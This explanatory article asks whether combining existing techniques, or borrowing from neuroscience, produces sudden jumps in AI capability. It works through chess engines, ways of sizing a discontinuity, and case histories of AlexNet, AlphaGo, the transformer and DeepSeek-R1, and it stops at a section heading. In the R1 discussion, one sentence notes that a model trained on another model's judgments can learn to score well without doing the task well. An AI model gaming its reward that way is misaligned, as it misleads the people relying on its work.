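# Whether recombined techniques and neuroscience insights can drive sudden AI progress

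## The claim, and how a jump in progress is measured

Algorithmic progress is improvement in artificial intelligence (AI) that comes from better methods rather than more computing power or data. Researchers have often made new methods by combining existing techniques, and they credit some methods to the study of brains and behaviour. From this history, some forecasters conclude that one more such idea could quickly make AI much more capable, while others expect gradual gains.

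Most of the disputed methods are for neural networks. A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through layers of simple arithmetic units. Adjustable numbers, called parameters, set how strongly each unit affects the next. Training improves the outputs by adjusting these parameters over many examples to reduce a number called the loss. A language model predicts the next word or piece of a word in a text, and its loss measures how far its predictions are from the real text.

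Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in a training run. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) uses the common approximation C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of words or word-pieces in the training text. Training a network with one billion parameters on 20 billion word-pieces therefore takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

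Two network designs come up often in this debate. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which was standard for language tasks before 2017, processes a text one piece at a time and carries a running summary forward. The transformer, introduced in 2017, uses an operation called attention to weigh all the earlier pieces of the text directly. Current language models are transformers.

### The 2012 claim and its chess example

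Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who researched the long-term risks of AI, made an early version of the claim in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). They listed "better algorithms" and "progress in psychology and neuroscience" among the accelerators of AI, or developments that could bring advanced AI sooner. Taken literally, this claim is fairly modest, because such developments could bring advanced AI sooner without any single advance causing a large jump. The claim that one advance could cause such a jump needs separate evidence.

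Their evidence on algorithms came from chess. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue played at the level of the world champion, Garry Kasparov, using about 1.5 trillion instructions per second. In 2003 a program called Deep Junior played at that level using about 0.015 trillion. The computing power needed had fallen by a factor of 100 in six years, halving about every eleven months. Hardware that doubled in speed every two years would have become only eight times faster over the same period.

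The comparison assumes that the two machines were equally strong. Deep Blue beat Kasparov 3.5–2.5 (IBM, *Deep Blue*), whereas Deep Junior drew with him, with one win each and four draws (ChessBase, *Kasparov vs Deep Junior ends in 3-3 draw*, 2003). Six games are weak evidence of strength, however. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of AI, points out that Deep Blue's win does not imply that it had a higher rating than Kasparov. According to the group, the best machine rating passed the best human rating in 2006.

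The hardware figures are even less certain. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999), by the chips' designer, explains that Deep Blue got most of its computing power from 480 custom chess chips. These chips do not execute ordinary instructions, so the 1.5 trillion figure is a conversion. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, put the equivalent at 3 trillion. The two engineers whose figures Muehlhauser and Salamon used chose 1.5 trillion from a range of one to three trillion to make the arithmetic easier. IBM gives the machine's speed as 11.38 billion floating-point operations per second, which is a lower number than Deep Junior's 15 billion instructions, though the units differ. Most of the hundredfold gap therefore seems to depend on how one converts the custom chips' work into ordinary instructions.

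Better-controlled tests do confirm a large gain. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the author ran a modern chess engine, Stockfish 8, at the speeds of older machines and found that it would reach Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop processor. The improvement is equivalent to two to three orders of magnitude of computing power, though it shrinks on very slow machines, where no algorithm can do much. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares two versions of the same engine. The 2013 version needed 32 times the computing power to match the 2021 version. The author attributes 50–70% of the rating gain over those eight years to algorithms, based only on fast games.

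Comparing two machines six years apart cannot show whether any of this progress was sudden. That requires a continuous record, such as AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, which follows the ratings of the best programs from 1984 to 2018. It reports no jump as large as ten years of ordinary progress. The one notable jump, in 2008, equaled four years of ordinary progress, and part of it came from new hardware that the testers introduced at about the same time. So although chess algorithms improved enormously, they did so fairly smoothly.

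The example is irrelevant to neuroscience and doesn't show whether the better chess programs combined existing techniques. It is also limited to chess. The AI researcher Paul Christiano offered prizes for experiments of this kind in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. He valued chess for its long history and clear measures of performance, but granted that other domains matter more for future AI.

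### Four questions in one claim

The claim that a new insight could transform AI combines four questions: where the idea came from, how large its effect was, how fast the effect arrived, and whether anyone could have foreseen it. People often infer the answer to one from the answer to another. The transformer is a good example of why that inference fails.

*Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025), a review of the links between neuroscience and AI, traces attention to the human visual system. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer cut the training compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 7.2, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7. That estimate does not depend on whether human vision inspired attention.

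The size of an improvement also doesn't determine how quickly it arrives or how predictable it is. The transformer appeared in a single paper, but its advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the LSTM was 7.9 times less efficient than the transformer at an easy target loss and 29 times less efficient at a harder one. A laboratory that tried both designs on a small budget would have seen a useful improvement but could easily have missed how much larger it would become. Developers got the full benefit only as they spent more on training.

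### Recombination and borrowing from the brain

Recombination means making a new method by joining techniques that had each been published before. The term can apply to every invention, since all programs consist of known operations and every inventor starts from what exists. The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the phrase "adjacent possible" for roughly the set of things within one step of what people already have. *Epistemic integration and social segregation of AI in neuroscience* (2023) applies this idea to AI and neuroscience, on the view that each field keeps widening what the other can reach next. That is plausible, but it makes everything new a recombination, so the label no longer helps anyone predict which combination will matter.

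The definition is useful if applying it requires naming the parts, finding each one in an earlier publication, and checking whether the inventors also had to add something of their own. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a team that gave a language model further training on carefully cleaned scientific text, and also had it answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. On mathematics tests, the cleaned text alone improved performance more than a 67-fold increase in training compute would have. Adding the voting raised the equivalent increase to more than 2,000-fold.

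This looks like a striking case of two techniques achieving far more together than either would alone. But voting took at least 64 times as much computation per answer, so part of the gain came from extra computing at a later stage. The cleaning technique was also new, so strictly speaking the method was half recombination and half invention. Many real cases are probably mixed in this way, so it makes sense to ask how much of a method was old before asking whether it counts as recombination.

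A neuroscience insight is a finding or theory about brains, learning or behaviour that someone uses in designing an AI method. Such insights can shape a method in very different ways, so it helps to distinguish three grades of influence when assessing claims about them.

Loose inspiration is the weakest form of borrowing. The designer takes a word or a general idea from the study of minds, and no biological detail constrains the design. The claim that attention in AI came from human vision belongs here unless someone can identify a specific mechanism that the inventors copied. *Bridging Brains and Machines* asserts the link in one sentence without naming a mechanism. Such borrowing is common. *The many faces of deep learning* (2019) observes that psychology has supplied ideas for many components of AI systems without any knowledge of how brains implement them.

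The influence is stronger when an engineer transfers a specific mechanism, so that the method depends on an arrangement or rule that researchers had found in brains or behaviour. *The Computational Lens* (2023) attributes the key idea of convolutional networks, a design for recognising images, to the primate visual system. It also says that animal learning inspired reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, but "on a normative level". Engineers chiefly borrowed an account of what a learner should achieve, which falls somewhere between an idea and a mechanism.

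In later discovery, engineers build a method for their own reasons and neuroscientists afterwards find that the brain does something similar. The finding may well suggest that the method is a good one, but it cannot have caused the method. It is easy to mistake the finding for the source because the two fields influence each other. *Cognitive computational neuroscience* (2018) describes how neural networks now serve as leading models of how the brain recognises objects. A resemblance between a network and a brain is therefore weak evidence of which field borrowed from the other, and publication dates are usually better evidence.

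### Sizing a jump

A discontinuity is a single advance that lifts a measure of progress well above its past trend. Its size is the number of years that progress at the earlier rate would have taken to produce the same lift. This definition follows AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.

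Suppose the best chess rating has risen by 50 points a year for two decades and stands at 3,000, and then a new program is rated 3,200. That 200-point jump equals four years of progress at the previous rate, so the program is a four-year discontinuity. If ratings had been rising by 20 points a year, the same program would be a ten-year discontinuity.

The size of a jump therefore depends partly on the baseline, and choosing the baseline takes judgement, as AI Impacts acknowledges. Its two accounts of the chess record differ slightly, with one giving a jump of a bit over five years in 2007 and the other a jump of four years in 2008. The choice of metric can matter much more. When a company sells the first scooter of a new model, the number of such scooters goes from zero to one, which is formally infinitely many years of progress. AI Impacts excludes such cases. It also expects jumps to be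 more likely in distance per dollar on one brand of scooter than in distance per dollar by any means of transport. It regards jumps of more than about ten years as rare on broad measures that people care about.

The same speed-up can equal different numbers of years of hardware progress, depending on the size of the problem. The fast Fourier transform, a quick way to split a signal into its frequencies, reduces the work for N samples from about N² operations to about N log₂ N. That is a factor of 4 for 16 samples and about 100 for 1,024 samples. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, the transform saves four years of waiting at 16 samples and about thirteen at 1,024. In *Sustaining the Exponential Growth of Embedded Digital Signal Processing Capability*, a 2004 workshop paper, the engineers Shaw and Richards give a range from one year to more than 20. They argue that nobody can predict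 when such an algorithm will be discovered, but that once it has been, its payoff at each problem size is perfectly predictable.

For neural networks, the usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If the new method reaches that level with compute C and the old method needs C′, the gain is C′/C. For example, if the new method reaches a loss of 2.5 with 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the old one needs 10²² FLOP, the gain is 5.

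Davidson and colleagues introduced the term to compare improvements on tests with different scoring, but the idea is older. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) used "effective compute", which counts better methods as if they were extra hardware. By its figures, the physical compute of the largest experiments rose 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while effective compute rose 7.5 million-fold, so better methods contributed a factor of 25.

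A compute-equivalent gain is specific to the test used to measure it. InstructGPT, a technique that trains a language model on human examples and preferences so that it follows instructions, has an estimated gain above 3,900 at following instructions and no gain on many other language tests. The larger number therefore does not represent a 3,900-fold advance in AI overall. The definition also treats the gain as a fixed factor, but some gains grow with scale, so Gundlach and colleagues replace the factor with a function of compute.

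The two units convert into each other. If better methods have been halving the compute needed every T years, a method with gain G is worth T × log₂ G years of past progress. Ho and colleagues put the halving time for language models at 8.4 months. Their gain of 7.2 for the transformer is therefore worth log₂ 7.2 × 8.4 months, or about two years. Even the top of their interval, a gain of 45.7, is worth a little under four years.

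The transformer, one of the field's most celebrated advances, is therefore a rather small discontinuity by this measure, mainly because the trend around it was so steep. However, a discontinuity should be measured against the trend before the advance, and the 8.4-month halving time covers 2012 to 2023, which includes the transformer and the years after it. Ho and colleagues estimate that progress was slower before 2017 than after, though the estimate is noisy. If the earlier halving time had been two years, a 7.2-fold gain would equal 5.7 years of progress.

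### Sudden ideas, sudden scores and sudden effects

Three things can be sudden: the arrival of an idea, a rise in a benchmark (a standard test of performance), and an effect on the world. The transformer was a sudden idea, but it took years of growing budgets to realize its benefits. The public saw a sudden result from Deep Blue, which lost to Kasparov 4–2 in February 1996 and beat him in May 1997. But even a small difference in strength can decide a match, and the ratings of chess programs show no such jump.

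AI can also change the world quickly without any discontinuity in its progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* distinguishes speed from discontinuity and quotes Christiano's account of continuous progress, in which very powerful AI comes before incredibly powerful AI. Christiano guesses that the gap between them would be years, but progress could still be continuous if the gap were shorter. Steep, smooth progress could change an economy faster than governments can respond without ever departing from its trend.

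One argument that a smooth technical trend could produce a sudden effect is that payoffs have thresholds. Boats, for example, improve little by little until one of them can reach the next island. AI Impacts answers with an example about guns. If a gun became a hundred times more useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers would pay up to nearly a hundred times as much to build one. Buyers would get a far better gun at a far higher price, so value for money would hardly change despite the jump in bullet speed. Nuclear weapons seem to fit this pattern, with an abrupt leap in explosive power per unit of mass but no obvious one in cost-effectiveness. AI Impacts adds that new software usually replaces something only slightly worse, so users have little reason to switch quickly.

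The gun argument is good when people can see the prize in advance, because it relies on their spending heavily to reach it. It is much weaker for an idea that is cheap to carry out and that nobody expected. No one has used up the gain by competing for it beforehand, so the first group to have the idea could keep a large part of it. We can use the history of particular methods to test whether sudden insights in AI are in fact cheap and unforeseen.

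## Case histories of methods built from existing techniques

The usual examples of sudden progress through recombination are AlexNet (2012), AlphaGo (2015–2016), the transformer (2017) and the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025. Developers described all of these in detail except OpenAI's o1, so one can date most of the techniques they combined and compare the first measured gain with later gains.

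### AlexNet

AlexNet is a neural network that recognises objects in photographs. Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, graduate students at the University of Toronto, built it in 2012 with their adviser, Geoffrey Hinton. The historian Hansen Hsu (2025) traces the origins of its parts in *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*. The oldest is backpropagation, which compares a network's output with the desired output and adjusts the parameters layer by layer, from last to first. Hinton and two colleagues rediscovered it and published it in 1986. Yann LeCun, a postdoctoral researcher with Hinton, then used it to train convolutional networks to read handwritten digits. A convolutional network applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image.

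For about two decades afterwards, neural networks could not consistently beat other methods. Two developments outside AI research changed that. Graphics chips (GPUs) do many multiplications at once, and Nvidia's CUDA software, released in 2007, let programmers use them for work other than graphics. The web supplied huge numbers of photographs. Fei-Fei Li and her students finished labelling a collection called ImageNet in 2009, and in 2010 Li started a yearly contest in which every team trained on about 1.2 million ImageNet images and sorted new ones into 1,000 categories.

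Krizhevsky already had GPU code for a convolutional network, which he had trained on a much smaller set of images. He extended the code to run on two GPUs, which could train a network with 60 million parameters in under a week. He spent about a year adjusting and retraining the network on a computer in his bedroom. A network that large can memorise its training images instead of learning general patterns. The size of ImageNet reduced that risk, as did dropout, a recent technique that switches off random units during training. Very little of this was new in kind, and the team mainly made a known design work at a much larger size.

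The lag was about three years if ImageNet counts as the last part, and there was hardly any if dropout does. Dan Cireşan and colleagues in Switzerland had also come close in 2011, when their GPU-trained convolutional network, DanNet, won four image-recognition contests. Those contests used smaller datasets, and Hsu notes that the results did not change the field.

The contest measured top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among a program's five best guesses. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), gives the winning errors for 2010, 2012 and 2014. The 2011 figure comes from *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019), and the 2015 and 2017 figures come from a textbook, *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026). In the last column, 1.57 means that the error was divided by 1.57 in a year.

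| Year | Winning top-5 error | Yearly reduction factor since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 1.09 |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 1.57 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 1.56 |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 1.88 |
| 2017 | 2.25% | 1.26 |

AlexNet beat the runner-up by 10 percentage points, or about 11 according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025). The figures probably differ because the team reported two results, 16.4% and 15.3%.

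AlexNet cut the error by 9.4 percentage points in 2012, against 2.4 the year before. That equals about four years of progress at the previous year's rate, or about five if measured by proportional reductions. However, a single year is a weak baseline, and the image categories changed slightly between the early contests. The later rows are more informative. The error kept falling at almost the same proportional rate for two more years, and then faster, so AlexNet looks more like the start of a steeper trend than a one-off jump.

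The trend became steeper because the field had started improving deep networks, meaning networks with many layers, which it had previously neglected. Nobody entered one in 2010 or 2011. AlexNet was the only one in 2012, and by 2014 nearly every entry was deep.

The organisers retired the classification contest after 2017, when the winning entry's error rate was less than half that of a trained human. As of 2026, transformers do much of the work that convolutional networks used to do, but developers still use backpropagation to train large networks on graphics chips or similar hardware.

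### AlphaGo

Go has about 250 legal moves in a typical position, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no program can search every line of play. Before AlphaGo, no one had found a good formula for judging who is ahead, either. AlphaGo, built by the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, dealt with both problems by combining neural networks with an existing search method.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) cites earlier sources for nearly every part of its program, AlphaGo. Policy-gradient learning, which makes a program more likely to repeat moves that led to a win, dates from 1992. By 1994, researchers were using self-play to train networks to judge Go positions. Monte Carlo tree search, which dates from 2006, estimates a move's value by playing many quick simulated games from it, and runs most of its simulations on the moves that have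 done well so far. Large convolutional networks had succeeded at classifying photographs in 2012.

The team started with a policy network, a convolutional network that treats the board as a 19 × 19 image and gives each legal move a probability. It learned from 30 million positions in human games and predicted the expert's move 57% of the time. A second, much simpler predictor was right only 24% of the time but about 1,500 times faster, which made it suitable for simulated games. The team then trained a copy of the policy network by policy-gradient learning, in games against its own earlier versions. The trained copy won more than 80% of its games against the original.

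The last network, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. The team first trained it on complete human games, but it memorised the outcomes because successive positions in a game are nearly identical. So they generated 30 million new positions, each from a separate game that the improved policy network played against itself.

During a match, the search goes down the tree by choosing at each step the move with the highest Q + u. Here Q is the average result of the move so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits. The bonus steers the search towards plausible moves and shrinks as the search explores them. At the end of each path, the program evaluates the position as

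V = (1 − λ)v + λz,

where v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one quick simulated game, and λ is 0.5. After thousands of such passes AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

The value network was the main new component, since earlier attempts to learn position evaluation for full-sized Go had been weak. The team also had to work out how to run slow networks on GPUs while a fast search ran on CPUs.

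AlphaGo on a single machine had an Elo rating of 2,890, compared with 1,929 for Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program. A 230-point gap gives the stronger player a 79% chance of winning and is roughly one amateur rank, so AlphaGo led by about four ranks. In October 2015, a version running on many machines beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in formal games and 3–2 in faster informal ones. In March 2016, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1.

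Silver and colleagues also rated versions with parts removed. Where the policy network is missing, a simpler move predictor guides the search.

| Version of AlphaGo (single machine) | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and simulated games | 2,890 |
| Policy network and simulated games | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Value network and simulated games | 2,077 |
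| Value network only | 1,655 |
| Policy network only, without search | 1,517 |
| Simulated games only | 1,457 |

AlphaGo was strong because its policy and value networks each brought a large gain, and the two gains came close to adding up. Added to the version with simulated games only, the policy network brings 959 rating points and the value network 620. Together they bring 1,433, slightly less than the sum of 1,579. For these two networks, the ratings don't support the idea that recombination works because the parts achieve far more together than separately, as is sometimes supposed.

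The gains also came in stages. *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Maddison, Huang and colleagues, December 2014) described a 12-layer network that predicted 55% of expert moves, compared with 35% to 39% for strong Go programs. Maddison and colleagues had already combined the network with Monte Carlo tree search, and the combined program won 87% of its games against the network alone. Several of them went on to build AlphaGo. The AlphaGo paper compares its own 57% prediction accuracy with 44%, the best result from other groups, which makes the improvement look larger than it was inside DeepMind. The first combination of a deep network with tree search came about two years after AlexNet, and the match with Fan Hui came about three years after AlexNet.

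Clark and Storkey reported the 44% result in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go* (2014). They had the same idea independently and published it in the same month. Evidently, any capable group that had followed image recognition research could have built at least this part of AlphaGo.

DeepMind's later versions of AlphaGo brought a larger improvement than the original jump. Around the new year of 2017, a version called Master won 60 online games in a row against professionals. Its rating was 4,858, about 1,700 points above the version that beat Fan Hui, though the two ratings come from different tournaments. AlphaGo Zero then learned without any human games, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi, and MuZero learned without being given the rules. People can no longer compete with the best Go programs. Training a network by rewarding it for results that a program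 can check has since become central to language models.

### The transformer

The transformer grew out of work on machine translation. By 2014 the standard approach used one recurrent network, often an LSTM, to process a sentence and another to produce the translation. The first network had to compress the whole sentence into a fixed-size summary for the second, which worked badly for long sentences. Attention, introduced that year, let the second network use every word of the original and weight those words differently for each word it produced.

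Luong, Pham and Manning (2015) found in *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* that adding one form of attention to systems that already used other recent techniques raised their BLEU scores by 5.0 points. BLEU scores a translation out of 100 for its overlap with human translations.

Self-attention, from 2016 and 2017, applies attention within a single text, so each word gathers information from the words around it. Researchers used it for reading comprehension and summarisation, nearly always on top of a recurrent network. Two other components, residual connections and layer normalisation, made deep networks easier to train. A residual connection adds a layer's input x to its output, so the layer only has to learn a correction. Image-recognition researchers had shown its value by 2016. Layer normalisation, also from 2016, rescales the numbers inside a network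 to a standard range.

In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) removed the recurrent network and kept the rest. Each word produces three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The query describes what the word is looking for and the key what it has to offer, while the value carries the information it passes on. For a whole text at once, the calculation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V,

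where Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values, d is the length of each key, and softmax turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to 1.

Suppose the keys have 64 entries, and a query scores 16 against one word and 0 against another. Dividing by √64 = 8 gives 2 and 0, and softmax turns these into weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 88% the first word's value and 12% the second's. Without the division, the first word would get nearly all the weight, and small changes to the parameters would make almost no difference to the result, so the network would learn very slowly.

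A transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel, so that, for example, one can follow grammar while another links a pronoun to its noun. It then passes each word through a small ordinary neural network. Both steps have a residual connection and layer normalisation, and together they form a block that the original model repeats six times. Attention alone ignores word order, so the model adds values from sine and cosine waves to the input to mark each word's position.

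For the Transformer, Jakob Uszkoreit proposed replacing recurrence with self-attention, and Noam Shazeer proposed the scaling, the multiple heads and the wave pattern that encodes word position. The most consequential change was removing recurrence. An LSTM needs n sequential steps to read n words, whereas a self-attention layer needs a fixed number, which suits GPUs. The Transformer appeared about a year after layer normalisation and three years after attention, both of which it reused.

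The transformer's first gains in translation were modest. The large model scored 28.4 BLEU from English to German, against 26.36 for the best earlier system, which combined several models. Luong and colleagues had gained more than twice as much from attention alone, although over a weaker baseline. From English to French, the large model scored 41.8, against 41.29 for the best earlier system (the paper's text also gives 41.0, which would put it slightly behind). The smaller model scored 38.1 in French, below every earlier system in the comparison.

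The reduction in computation was more impressive. In German, the smaller transformer beat the best earlier system by about one point with roughly 1/23 of the training computation. Its training used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP and took twelve hours on eight GPUs.

Vaswani and colleagues also tested the model with individual parts changed. Using one head instead of eight lowered the score on their development set by 0.9 points. Replacing the wave pattern with position markers that the model learned lowered it by 0.1. Removing dropout, a well-known training technique that competitors could also use, lowered it by 1.2. So using multiple heads, one of the team's inventions, mattered about as much as dropout, while the wave pattern, another of their inventions, hardly mattered.

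In 2018, Google and OpenAI trained transformers on large amounts of ordinary text to produce BERT and the first GPT. The leading language models of 2026 are still transformers, though many of their parts have changed. For example, DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has a more compact form of attention and uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token (a word or part of a word).

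### Reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1, in 2024, but kept most of the training details secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), so R1 is the better case to examine.

Policy-gradient learning, from 1992, was again the oldest part. PPO, a widely used version, followed in 2017. In 2022 researchers showed that language models solve more problems when prompted to write out intermediate steps, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In 2024 DeepSeek simplified PPO into GRPO. The last part was DeepSeek-V3-Base, the version of DeepSeek-V3 trained only to predict text.

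DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with the following loop. The program takes a question whose answer a computer can check, such as a mathematics problem with a numerical solution or a programming task with test cases. The model writes 16 answers, each with its reasoning. Simple rules give a reward for a correct result and another for putting the reasoning and the answer in the right places. The program then compares each answer with the rest of its group:

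Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer i, and Aᵢ is its advantage. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Suppose all 16 answers follow the format and four are correct. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. To keep the changes small, the method caps how much one update can gain by shifting the probabilities and penalizes the model for drifting too far from a reference copy. Training ran for 10,400 steps, with 32 questions in each.

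PPO needs a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO does without this network by comparing each answer with the other 15 in its group.

The loop can only improve the model on problems that it sometimes solves already. If all 16 answers are wrong, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from the question. DeepSeek's base model solved 15.6% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, which was enough to start from. The model had seen many examples of worked reasoning, because its training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, as well as web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models.

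By the end of training, R1-Zero solved 77.9% of the AIME problems at the first attempt, and 86.7% with voting over repeated answers. Its answers grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had given it examples of this during the reinforcement learning. Scores and answer lengths both jumped at step 8,200 because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer.

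As with the transformer, the novelty was mostly an omission. Developers had normally trained a model on human-written solutions before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that stage for R1-Zero. The model's output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built R1 itself in stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) summarises them. DeepSeek first trained the model on a few thousand readable examples, then used more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. It next trained the model on about 800,000 selected answers and other texts, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded what people prefer. These stages raised the AIME score only from 77.9% to 79.8%, but the score on a test of general helpfulness rose from 24.7 to 87.6.

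The rise from 15.6% measures R1-Zero's improvement over its own base model, not over the best earlier system, o1. R1 roughly matched o1. Freethink's 2025 essay *There are no new ideas in AI* rates R1's reasoning as equivalent to that of similar closed models from OpenAI and Google. o1 came about two years after chain-of-thought prompting, and R1 came about a month after the release of DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI's secrecy protected its lead for only months, which counts against the idea that the first group to find a cheap and unexpected method could keep most of the gain.

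DeepSeek reported little improvement in software engineering because the tests took too long to run inside the training loop. Developers have since overcome that weakness, and by late 2026 the leading models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The other limitation in the R1 paper is harder to remove. For work such as essays, no simple rule can separate good results from bad ones, and a model trained on another model's judgments can learn to score well without doing the task well.

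### Could the gains have come from new hardware?

If the ideas were old, faster chips may explain the timing and most of the effect. The best evidence for this comes from Go. In 2008 Sutskever and a colleague trained a convolutional network with one hidden layer to predict experts' moves, and it got 34.6% of them right. Six years later Maddison, Sutskever and colleagues reached 55% with twelve layers. They also tested networks of different sizes against an older program, GnuGo. A small three-layer network won 3.4% of its games, a wider three-layer one won 61.8%, and the twelve-layer one won 97.2%. The networks all used the same idea, and only growing computing power made the largest one practical.

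Advances in computing power made AlexNet possible, since nobody could have trained it in 1990. But they weren't enough to make the field use deep networks. The other contestants in the 2012 ImageNet competition could have bought the same graphics cards, and none of them entered a deep network.

AlphaGo's results allow a direct comparison of the effects of extra hardware and of its two neural networks. The version that ran on many machines had 25 times as many CPUs and 22 times as many GPUs as the single-machine version, and its rating was 250 points higher. The two networks added 1,433 points on a single machine. This comparison somewhat understates the role of hardware, because the networks needed about a month of training on 50 GPUs.

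The transformer is the hardest of the four cases to explain by hardware, because it produced better German translations with less computation. Its advantage still depended on the kind of hardware available, since a design that handles all words at once gains little speed on a chip that does one thing at a time. Across the four cases, hardware explains well why a method did not work earlier, but it explains poorly why one group succeeded when others had similar machines.

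### Did each breakthrough unlock new data?

The Freethink essay offers a different account. It argues that the techniques behind four breakthroughs existed by the 1990s, and that each breakthrough gave AI a new source to learn from. Deep networks learned from ImageNet, and transformers learned from the text of the web. The third breakthrough was training on human ratings of answers, and the fourth was reasoning, which learned from "verifiers" such as calculators and compilers. The essay argues that if nobody had invented the transformer, another design would have learned from the same text. It therefore expects the next big advance to come from new data, perhaps video or robots.

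The essay's best evidence is an experiment in which researchers spent about a year adjusting a state-space model, a different kind of network, until it performed about as well as a transformer trained on the same data. The essay infers that a dataset sets an upper limit on what any model can learn from it. However, two designs can perform equally well without either having reached a limit. The experiment also doesn't show that developers would have reached this performance as soon without the transformer, since the state-space model took a year of work and the researchers had the transformer's results as a target.

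The ImageNet record is a more direct test. The dataset was available for the 2010 and 2011 contests, when progress was slow, and the organisers did not change it between 2012 and 2014, when the winning error fell from 16.4% to 6.7%. New data can't account for that fall. ImageNet was probably necessary for AlexNet, though, given how little attention DanNet got for its results on smaller datasets.

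The transformer's first results also fit poorly with the essay's claim, because Vaswani and colleagues trained on the same standard collections of translated sentences as their competitors. Transformers were trained on web text later, with BERT and GPT. That text had also been available for LSTMs, but transformers needed less computation to learn from it. This fits a weaker version of the claim, in which a method is valuable largely because it lets developers use more data.

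The essay's list omits AlphaGo. AlphaGo learned from human expert games, as other programs had for years. Its value network also trained on 30 million new positions, which AlphaGo's own policy networks had generated. If self-play counts as a data source, the distinction between a new method and new data mostly disappears. The same is largely true of R1. Compilers and answer keys are old, but they became useful for training only once a language model could produce correct solutions often enough to reward.

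### The limits of case histories

All four methods were chosen because they succeeded. Their histories can show that successful methods often consist of known parts, but not how often combinations of known parts succeed, which is what a forecaster needs to know. Four successes would mean a success rate of 20% if researchers tried 20 comparable combinations over the period, but only 0.2% if they tried 2,000.

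Nobody knows how many combinations researchers have tried, because they seldom publish the ones that fail. Successful papers cite a few of them. The Go networks of 1994, 1996 and 2008 are known partly because Maddison and colleagues listed them as forerunners with modest success. "Attention Is All You Need", the transformer paper, names three other designs that also tried to avoid reading word by word: the Extended Neural GPU, ByteNet and ConvS2S. They used convolutions instead of attention, and few people remember them now. The early Go networks also show why failed combinations shouldn't be dismissed, because the same combination worked once the networks were large enough.

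A method's ingredients are also much easier to name afterwards. The transformer paper cites 40 works, of which perhaps four are usually credited as ingredients. Dropout is not usually among them, although removing it hurt performance more than removing the extra attention heads. Freethink traces the way language models learn to predict text back to Claude Shannon's work in the 1940s. With so many possible starting points, a writer can make the lag between ingredient and method almost any length. For R1, it is 33 years counting from policy gradients or one month counting from the base model.

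These accounts come mostly from people whose methods succeeded. The developers of AlphaGo, the transformer and R1 described their own work, and Hsu thanks Hinton for reviewing his history of AlexNet. Developers know the details best, but they have little reason to dwell on luck or on rivals who nearly succeeded first.

Simultaneous discovery is better evidence because it doesn't depend on hindsight. Two groups published deep networks for Go in the same month of 2014, and DanNet came a year before AlexNet. In both cases several people saw that the parts belonged together, which is some reason to think the combinations would have arrived within a year or two regardless of who made them. R1 is weaker evidence because DeepSeek already knew from o1 that the goal was reachable.

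## Case histories of methods credited to brain and behavioural science

AlexNet, AlphaGo and R1 each relied on convolutional networks, learning from reward, or both. These two methods are also the ones most often credited to the study of brains and behaviour. If engineers did get them from that study, more of it might yield something equally useful. However, a finding that engineers left unused for decades cannot by itself explain a sudden jump.

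### The case for influence

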